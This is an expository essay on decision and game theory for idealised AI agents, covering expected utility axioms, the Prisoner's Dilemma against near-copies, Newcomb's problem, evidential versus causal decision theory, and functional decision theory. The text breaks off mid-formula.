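# Decision theory and game theory for idealised AI agents: strategic and moral reasoning

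## Agents, utilities and games: the background

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Game theory extends this to several agents, where what each one gets depends on what the others do. Both fields work mostly with an idealised agent, a model of a chooser with consistent preferences, coherent probabilities and no errors of reasoning. Economists and philosophers built that model with people and firms in mind, but it is now also used for AI agents. These are programs that pursue a goal on someone's behalf with little supervision, and they are usually built on a large language model (a system trained to predict text).

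Suppose two haulage companies each use an AI agent to plan routes, and each agent learns of a closed bridge on the other company's route. Passing the news on ("cooperating") costs the agent's own company 1 unit of profit in staff time and saves the other company 3. Keeping quiet is "defecting". The agents must decide at the same time, cannot talk first and will never deal with each other again. If each agent cares only about its own company, defecting seems right, since it saves 1 whatever the other agent does. But if both agents run on the same language model, the reasoning that leads one to defect will probably lead the other to defect too, leaving both companies worse off than if both had cooperated. Should an ideal reasoner treat the other agent's choice as a fact it cannot influence, or should it take the similarity between them into account?

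The shared model is realistic. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each sent a Claude-powered agent to haggle over books with their colleagues' agents. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, give one reason to expect more of this: users all want one of the few most capable models. Even models from rival companies resemble one another, for instance in the errors they make. Classical game theory assumes that separate agents decide independently, but Kundu and colleagues doubt that anyone should take this for granted in an economy of AI agents.

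### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

An agent prefers B to A when it judges B to be more desirable or choice-worthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preference as a judgement that explains choices, while many economists identify preference with the choices themselves. On either view, a utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options.

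If the numbers record only an order, they are no use for decisions under risk, because comparing gambles also requires knowing how far apart the options are. Suppose one coin flip is between options numbered 2 and 4, and another is between options numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But an ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order, so the 5 could be a 10, and then the second flip would have the higher average, 5 against 3.

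Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, obtained that information by asking about lotteries. Suppose someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best as a holiday. We ask how likely Cardiff must be, in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, for the lottery to be exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If the answer is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability (here 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). We can then use the scale to evaluate other lotteries. One with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam is worth 0.6, so this person should choose Bangkok instead.

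All this assumes that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with four conditions on preference, their axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
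- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then it stays so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

By their theorem, an agent satisfies all four if and only if there is some utility function for which it always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, only to choose as if it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* applies the same caution to related theorems, since the utilities and probabilities derived from an agent's preferences may not match its actual desires and beliefs.

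The theorem doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff represent the same preferences as 0, 0.75 and 1. For the same reason, the theorem gives no way to compare utilities between agents. Two people could agree on every lottery over the three cities even if one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Adding up utilities across agents, as many moral theories do, therefore requires a further assumption.

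Transitivity is the axiom with the best-known defence. An agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C, will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money to get A back. It then has A again but less money, and someone could repeat the trades. Completeness is harder to defend, because it is not obvious that a rational agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

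The most famous objection is to independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais raised it in 1953. A person will draw one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, which leaves 34 chances of $2,400 against 33 chances of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If $0 has a utility of zero, their first choice requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and their second requires the reverse. No utility function fits both choices, yet the people who make them do not seem obviously confused.

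Expected utility theory remains the prevailing account of how to pursue given ends. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion of this kind among four major challenges to it, alongside infinite value, incomparable goods and imprecise probabilities. An idealised agent satisfies the axioms by definition, so people who choose as Allais described do not refute the model. Their choices do count against treating it as a complete account of rationality.

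Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes the probabilities in a lottery as given, but the haulage agent has not been told how likely the other agent is to share its news. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers such cases. From a richer set of axioms, he derived both a utility function and a probability function, so that a sufficiently consistent agent acts as if it had definite degrees of belief. Savage divided each problem into acts, outcomes and states of the world, and assumed that the agent has no control over the states. In the haulage case, the relevant state is what the other agent does. The assumption seems harmless when the other agent is a stranger, but rival decision theories disagree about whether it holds for a near-copy.

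### Games and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In its simplest form, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that gives a payoff for every combination of actions. All the players choose once, at the same time. A strategy is a player's full plan for choosing. In a one-shot game, it can be a single action or a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to the actions. For example, a guard who must watch one of two doors benefits from mixing, since a burglar could exploit any fixed habit. In a repeated game, a strategy must specify how to choose after every possible history of play.

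One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player higher utility whatever the others do, and a dominant action strictly dominates every alternative. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, count the removal of dominated actions among the least controversial ideas in game theory. In most games, though, several actions remain, so theorists turn to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own.

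The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of both ideas. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The version below uses the payoffs from Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), with the row player's payoff first. Later references to the Prisoner's Dilemma are to this version.

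| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. If the other defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is therefore dominant for both players, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, because in any other outcome at least one player would gain by switching to defection. Mutual defection gives each player 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, each player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better for them, not the other's values or rationality.

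The game also does not require selfish players. The payoffs are utilities, so they already include everything the player cares about, including other people. An agent willing to give up 1 so that the other could gain 3 would have different payoffs, and so would not be playing this game. Two agents with generous but different aims can still face these payoffs.

The reference game can also be written in additive form. Each player starts with 1. Cooperating takes 1 from the cooperator and gives the other player 3. Mutual cooperation then yields 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, a lone defector gets 1 + 3 = 4, and a lone cooperator gets 1 − 1 = 0. This is the haulage case if each company would have made 1 that night without any news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a simple trade, in which Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must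 decide whether to hand theirs over. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, the payoffs are those in the table.

A Prisoner's Dilemma splits up like this only when the payoffs from the two mixed outcomes add up to the same total as those from the two matched ones, as here, where 4 + 0 = 3 + 1. If the lone defector's payoff were 5, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but cooperating would lower a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. With the original payoffs, a player who cooperates with probability p, against another who cooperates with probability q, has an expected payoff of 1 + 3q − p. If q is held fixed, every increase in p lowers that payoff. The standard argument for defection holds q fixed, and whether an agent facing its own near-copy may do so is debatable.

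### What the ideal leaves out, and what it is for

An idealised agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it would play perfect chess knowing only the rules. It also never misreads a payoff table or selects the wrong action. Real agents have limited time and computing power, and this matters most when they must predict another agent that has similar computing power and is trying to predict them.

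Third, the model leaves out uncertainty about the agent's aims. It starts from a utility function, but nobody can simply look up the utility function of a current AI system. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, accept that AI agents are optimisers but argue that we cannot be sure what they are optimising, because machine learning produces systems whose goals are opaque. They compare the designer to someone drafting a contract, who can never spell out every contingency. In the haulage case, the 1 and the 3 are the companies' numbers, and they are the agent's only if training and instructions have made them so.

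A model this far from real agents can still be useful for normative work on how an agent ought to choose, for engineers deciding what kind of agent to build, and for prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) separates the choices people ought to be disposed to make from those they are in fact disposed to make. The same evidence can bear on one and not the other. An early example came from Flood and Dresher, who had two colleagues play a Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row and found that the players did not defect in every round. John Nash, who read a draft of the report, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. He was right, but the result still counted against using the equilibrium to forecast the players' behaviour.

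Designing agents also differs from predicting their behaviour. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that someone who only wants to predict a game would like to know all its equilibria, whereas someone building the players has to get them to settle on a single good one. Theoretical results about AI agents are often purely conditional. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) claim only that certain things follow if an agent is rational, not that AI agents will behave as game theory predicts. They consider the assumption worth entertaining because AI systems have already played rationally in Go and poker. This is a fair defence for games with fixed rules and a known score, but a weaker one where the aims are in doubt. Whether real systems maximise expected utility is an empirical question.

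### How AI agents differ from people

Game theory was developed for players who have one body, a private mind and a continuous memory. AI agents can lack all three, and most arguments in the literature depend on four ways in which they differ from such players.

AI agents can be copied, so different people may send copies of the same software to act for them, and those copies may meet. Exact copies will be rarer than the phrase "the same model" suggests. For agents built on language models, Kundu and colleagues would require the same base model, numerical compression, surrounding software and instructions. The two haulage agents have different employers and so different instructions, which makes them near-copies at best.

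If an agent's source code is open, its opponent can read it before anyone moves and see how the agent will decide. This allows forms of commitment that people do not have.

One can simulate AI agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a financial regulator that runs copies of a trading agent in a fake exchange and fines the real firm if a copy breaks the rules. An agent that knows about this cannot tell whether it is in the real exchange or the fake one, so it may follow the rules in both.

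AI agents can also be reset. The paper's example is an AI system that takes over a car when the driver falls asleep and keeps no record afterwards. Each time it is activated, it cannot determine whether it has been activated before.

Hadfield and Koh add that a principal can choose an AI agent's preferences with some freedom, for instance by making it a stubborn bargainer. People have long chosen human negotiators for such traits, but only from the people available.

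Some of the choices that such agents face are also moral dilemmas, in the loose sense that moral claims conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not automatically a moral dilemma, because if the payoffs already include everything each player cares about, neither player faces conflicting claims. But if the haulage agent recognises both a duty of loyalty to its own company and a duty to spare others a loss three times the cost of preventing it, it must decide how much weight to give each duty before it can fill in its own payoffs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not specify how to weigh one company's utility against another's.

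## When a choice is evidence about what others will do

When two haulage agents run on the same language model, each agent's choice is evidence about the other's, and decision theorists disagree about how an agent should use that evidence when deciding. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) treats it like any other evidence, while one following causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what its act would cause.

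### Two formulas for expected utility

The probabilities in an expected-utility calculation have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her reasoning ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Causal and evidential decision theory differ over what kind of dependence the calculation should use.

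EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where the sum runs over the possible states S, P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. In effect, the agent imagines learning that it has done A, updates all its beliefs, and asks how good the news is.

CDT replaces the conditional probability with the probability of S under an intervention:

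U(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) × u(A, S)

The essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* describes the intervention as setting the action's value in a causal graph (a diagram of what causes what) and then calculating the payoff. This changes beliefs about the action's effects but not about its causes. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, even though the first toss doesn't influence the second. Placing the coin heads up by hand would provide no evidence about the next toss.

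Philosophers have written the causal formula in several ways. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that S would obtain if the agent did A. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978, and took V to measure how welcome an act is as news and U to measure how well it serves the agent's goals. Lewis's 1981 version averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. All these versions agree about Newcomb's problem, which made the dispute famous.

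### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A participant faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). She knows that a reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted she would take both.

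| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the participant makes, and let utility be proportional to money. Then

V(one box) = 1,000,000 × R

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R)

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, which happens when the predictor's accuracy, R, exceeds 0.5005. So an EDT agent takes one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. At 90% accuracy, the expected values are $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

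A CDT agent assigns a probability m to the million being in the box, and m doesn't depend on the agent's choice. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × m, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000 × m + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 for every m, and R doesn't affect the comparison.

The argument for taking both boxes has four premises:

1. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the participant does now can change that.
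2. If it is there, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000.
3. If it isn't, taking both pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing.
4. If one act does better than another in every state, and the choice between them has no effect on which state obtains, then the first act is the rational one.

The argument for taking one box also has four:

1. The predictor is right with probability R about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and R is above 0.5005.
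2. The participant knows nothing about herself that makes her harder or easier to predict than other people.
3. So she should give the million probability R if she takes one box, and 1 − R if she takes both.
4. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, calculated from these conditional probabilities.

The two sides can agree on all the facts about the boxes and the predictor but disagree about the principle at the end of each list. The example of the exam student shows that dominance reasoning needs some proviso, because without one it would imply that she shouldn't study. Causal theorists require only that the act have no effect on the state. Evidential theorists also require that it carry no information about the state, and the choice of boxes carries a great deal.

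The second premise of the one-box argument can easily fail. Suppose the predictor asked the participant only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She is one, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can then work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so an EDT agent in her place would take both boxes too.

One-boxers point out that they end up rich. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees but denies that this matters. In his view, the set-up rewards irrationality, giving a million dollars to nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box and only $1,000 to most people who rationally take both. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, adds that the fair comparison holds the contents of the box fixed, and that two-boxers then always do better. Nozick imagined a friend who could see inside the opaque box and who, whatever she saw, would want the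 participant to take both.

Some people feel that a perfect predictor would change the answer to Newcomb's problem, since the choice would then be between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal reply that a one-boxer who is certain of her million would still have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, also denies that certainty matters, and in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) he attributes the feeling to a cognitive illusion.

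Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one. The closest thing to a test is a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. The first box held 20 points, and the second held either 250 or nothing. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices, and that 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, taking one box yields 230 points on average and taking both yields 62.5, and 65% of the participants took one. But the program did not exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of what people would choose after careful thought.

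### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, and that the same choice is common in ordinary life even though Newcomb's predictor is imaginary. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other does not take theirs. For each prisoner, the other's choice plays the role of the prediction. Lewis reasoned that nobody has to make an actual prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could serve as one. The best such process would be to put a replica of the prisoner in the same predicament and watch what it does, and the other prisoner is a replica of sorts, though perhaps a poor one.

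In the reference game, let p be the probability that the other player's action matches one's own. Then

V(cooperate) = 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

V(defect) = 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p

If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, an EDT agent expects 3p from cooperating and 4 − 3p from defecting, so it cooperates when p exceeds 2/3. At p = 0.9, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting. A CDT agent holds the other player's probability of cooperating fixed, so it always expects 1 more from defecting. It therefore defects at any p, even against an exact copy of itself.

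The threshold is higher than in Newcomb's problem because a player gives up more by cooperating, relative to the possible gain. Lewis gave the formula for the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. In Newcomb's problem the prizes are $1,000 and $1,000,000, so the threshold is 0.5005. In the reference game a player gives up 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if the other cooperates, so r is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3.

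A high rate of agreement is not enough to justify cooperation, even under EDT. Suppose two agents each defect 95% of the time, independently of one another. They will agree in about 90% of games because both nearly always defect. One agent's cooperation would give it no evidence about the other's choice, so an EDT agent would defect. EDT recommends cooperation only if the probability that the other player cooperates is higher given one's own cooperation than given one's own defection, by more than 1/3. (When p is the same for both actions, this means p must be above 2/3.) Anyone who measures how often two AI agents agree would need to separate agreement due to correlated choices from agreement that occurs because both agents usually choose the same action independently.

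Strangers rarely meet the standard. Neal considers a player who regards herself as typical of some population and knows only n earlier cases from it, half of them cooperative. Her own choice adds one more case. By his formula, the probability that the next person cooperates is 1/(n + 1) higher if she cooperates than if she defects. With Lewis's prizes, EDT favours cooperation until n reaches about 1,000. In the reference game, the difference exceeds 1/3 only if n is below 2. So EDT and CDT agents would nearly always both defect against a stranger, and would choose differently only against a near-copy.

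Lewis would defect however alike the players were and however certain they were of deciding alike, because each would be "ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". Leslie (1991) replied with the case of an exact double in another part of the universe. If I throw a stone, my double must throw one too, or he isn't really my double. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as true causation for getting things done. A causal theorist can grant that the double's throw is certain and still deny that my throw makes any difference to it.

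A program can interact with an exact copy of itself, but Conitzer and Oesterheld complain that the philosophical literature gives engineers little help in building an agent that follows EDT. They say that one common type of learning program, which estimates the payoff of each action by trial and error, behaves more like a CDT agent, while some other learning methods lead to EDT-like behaviour. By choosing a training method, an engineer may therefore determine which theory the agent's behaviour resembles without having thought about it.

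### A hard case for EDT: the smoking lesion

Susan would like to smoke. She believes that a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and that smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to her, cancer is worth −100, and 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. Then V(smoke) is 1 − 80 = −79 and V(abstain) is −10, so a simple application of EDT tells her to abstain. But abstaining wouldn't protect her, because she either has the lesion or doesn't, and in both cases she is better off by 1 if she smokes. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain.

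Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by producing a craving, Susan can notice the craving before she decides, and the craving is already evidence that she has the lesion. Among people with the craving, smokers and abstainers are equally likely to have the lesion, so her choice gives her no further evidence and an EDT agent smokes.

The tickle defence works only if the common cause acts through desires or beliefs that the agent can detect. Neal describes a world in which everyone craves cigarettes equally and the lesion instead affects which decision rule people follow. There is no tickle in that world, so smoking really is evidence of having the lesion. Ahmed thinks this version is absurd, because a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. Ellery Eells, another defender of EDT, argued that a common cause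 cannot affect which rule a rational agent follows. Neal replies that intelligent people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for 57 years, so trying hard to be rational evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same rule.

Susan might also be able to buy a test for the lesion. Neal argues that an EDT agent would buy it and then smoke whatever the result, which he considers clearly irrational. Ahmed responds to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem by saying that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her act no longer indicates anything once she knows the result.

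The tickle defence does not make the two theories agree about near-copies. Ahmed observes that two players may share a way of deliberating as well as an inclination. Each player can then learn what that deliberation leads to only by finishing it, and by then she has decided. The EDT agent therefore still has its reason to cooperate, and still faces the objection that it is acting for the sake of good news.

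Neal illustrates that objection with an example. A voter is both tolerant, which inclines people towards the liberal candidate, and conscientious, which inclines them towards the conservative. Her tolerance has the stronger influence, so she supports the liberal. She also believes that her decision whether to vote indicates whether other conscientious people will vote, and most of them support the conservative. An EDT agent in her position would stay at home, because voting would be evidence that her opponents were voting too.

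### Hard cases for CDT: instability and the loss of money

Gibbard and Harper brought the story of Death in Damascus into decision theory. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time and survival is worth 100. If d is the man's probability that Death is waiting in Damascus, staying has a causal expected utility of 100 × (1 − d) and fleeing has one of 100 × d. If he decides to stay, d rises to 0.9, which makes staying worth 10 and fleeing 90, so he decides to flee instead. But then d falls to 0.1 and the values swap. Whatever he is about to do, CDT favours the other option. An EDT agent would value both cities at 10 and could pick either.

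Some causal theorists respond by asking for a ratifiable act, one that still looks best by the causal measure after the agent has become confident of doing it. Two-boxing passes this test, but going to either city fails it. Others, including Frank Arntzenius, look for a point where deliberation settles. Here that is d = 1/2, where both cities are worth 50 and the man has no reason to favour either. Neal describes how an agent might reach such a point in a related problem, where the participant can press a button to switch her provisional choice until a hidden timer makes it final. She keeps switching, so her final choice is in effect random.

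*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a way to make money from instability. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore has only a 25% chance of containing $3. His expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents that he could have avoided by taking neither box.

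A CDT agent buys a box anyway. It cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so it uses the probabilities it had before choosing. The seller expected it to buy at most one box, so at least one contains money. The two boxes' probabilities of containing money therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box appears to give an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once the agent has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. Agents following EDT or several other theories that favour one-boxing buy nothing.

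A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday the seller, who has already made her prediction, offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT, buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He cannot bind himself to do otherwise, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

Causal theorists have several replies, and Oesterheld and Conitzer go through them:

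- *Nobody could predict the buyer that well.* The seller needs only to beat chance. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes and still profit. And anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.
- *The buyer could toss a coin.* Orthodox CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes when she sees one.
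- *The buyer should choose only ratifiable acts.* Without a coin, there are none. Buying either box makes the other look better, and declining makes both look full.
- *The buyer should follow the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday.* This avoids the certain loss of 20 cents, but it doesn't help in the first version, which involves only one decision.
- *The buyer should not settle on a single set of probabilities.* He could consider several and judge each option by the worst. He would then decline both boxes, and he would still take both in Newcomb's problem.

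Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case "devastating" for orthodox CDT, and I think that is about right for a program whose code others can read. But the last reply shows that someone can avoid the trap and still two-box, so the argument counts more against the usual way of calculating causal expected utility than against the dominance principle. EDT can also be inconsistent over time. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, an EDT agent would pay beforehand to commit itself to one-boxing but, on seeing the money, would prefer to take both. Functional decision theory, which the next section covers, is partly a response to such cases.

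### When each answer is right

In an August 2026 analysis, Neal starts by asking how the predictor makes its predictions, a question most of the literature skips. He argues that CDT always gives the right answer, but that the answer depends on the predictor's method.

One method is to sort people into categories. Suppose 5% of people in one group take one box, 55% in another group do, and the first group makes up 80% of the population and the second 20%. A predictor who predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group, and for a random 14% or so of the larger group, will be right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. That is far above 0.5005 and needs no exotic technology, although the experimenter would have to deceive some early participants to collect the data. Neal thinks participants should take both boxes here, because their choices and the predictions have common causes,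 such as education or upbringing. Neal argues that if participants knew exactly what those causes were, they would take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke, so they should also take both without knowing. Ahmed rejects that last step for the same reason as before. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute.

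Neal's most useful device is an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor puts $1 million in every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves every opaque box empty. A participant who sees herself as typical still has evidential grounds for one-boxing, since her choice suggests what the majority does. But because everyone's opaque box has the same contents, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so one-boxing can no longer be defended on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

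Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma resembles this version, because the other player's choice is not a prediction made specially for one person. If members of a single population meet at random, cooperators do worse on average than defectors. Cooperators can do better only if there are several groups with different habits and people meet members of their own group. AI agents that meet near-copies are in this situation. In the reference game, pairs from a model that always cooperates would earn 3 each, and pairs from a model that always defects would earn 1 each. Neal would still have them defect, because he holds that no agent chooses which group it belongs to.

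The other method is simulation. Neal believes that near-perfect prediction of a person would require running a detailed simulation of her thoughts, and that the simulation would itself be conscious. A participant could not then tell whether she was the real one or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is simulated, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With even odds, and assuming that the simulated participant wants the real one to do well, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

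½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

so CDT and EDT agents both take one box. The intuition that it would be foolish to two-box against a nearly infallible predictor is then correct, but it gives no support to EDT over CDT.

This reasoning does not extend to the two haulage agents. Each knows which company it works for, and neither agent's output feeds into the other's decision, so a CDT agent has no causal reason to cooperate. That would change if one company first ran a copy of the other's agent to see what it would do. Neal also limits his conclusions to human participants. He doubts that the right choice for a digital agent must be the same as for a person, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

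## Deciding in advance: dispositions, promises and threats

CDT and EDT both evaluate an act at the moment of choice, using what the agent knows by then. But lenders, rivals and predictors often respond before that moment, based on what they expect the agent to do. The agent might therefore do better by deciding in advance how it will behave.

### Acts and policies

The standard example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, to which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) add numbers in *Functional Decision Theory*. A driver finds a man dying in the desert. She will take him to the city if he promises to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the promise, but 99% of the time she can tell whether he means it. For him, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

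Once a CDT agent is in the city, it gains nothing by paying, so it keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps the money, because it already knows that it is safe and would count the loss of $1,000 as bad news. But an agent that can foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave it in the desert.

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to everything the agent might observe. If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often, the two policies are worth

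Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Keep the money: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

As an act, keeping the money is better by $1,000. As a policy, paying is better by $979,010.

Many people would pay the driver, perhaps because they feel they owe her something. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, removed the debt. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money. Being the sort of agent that pays was worth

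½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

before the toss, and being the sort that refuses was worth nothing. But this agent will never meet Omega again, and if it pays it simply loses $100. Nesov added that it hears of the game only after the toss, so it had no chance to sign a contract binding itself to pay. It can only act as if it had signed one.

Refusing looks worse in a symmetric version, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 for certain, while one that always refuses gets nothing. But a commenter in a discussion of *counterfactual mugging* imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Whether paying is the better policy therefore depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet. If it will meet No-mega with probability m and the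 original Omega otherwise, paying is worth (1 − m) × $4,950 and refusing is worth m × $10,000, so refusing is better once m exceeds about a third.

### Updateless choice and functional decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that an ideal agent should choose policies rather than acts. The agent makes an updateless choice as follows:

1. It takes the probabilities it had before making any observation.
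2. It lists the available policies.
3. It calculates the expected utility of each policy from those earlier probabilities.
4. It selects the best policy.
5. It looks up what it has actually observed and does what the policy prescribes.

In most decisions, choosing a policy in advance gives the same result as ordinary updating. The best policy about umbrellas, for example, is to take one if it looks like rain, and following it means looking at the sky. The two methods give different results when a policy for one situation affects what happens in others, usually because somebody predicts the policy. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent choosing policies can always imitate one that updates first, but not the other way round.

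Updateless choice doesn't by itself lead to cooperation with a copy. An agent that judges policies only by their causal effects will still treat its copy's action as fixed. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, deals with this by having the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An FDT agent goes through four steps:

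1. It builds a model of the world in which one variable stands for the output of its own decision procedure, given its present inputs.
2. For each possible act, it sets that variable to the act.
3. It changes everything that depends on the variable, such as its own movements, a copy's movements and an accurate prediction, and leaves everything else alone.
4. It calculates the expected utility in each case and outputs the act with the highest.

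In symbols, it chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

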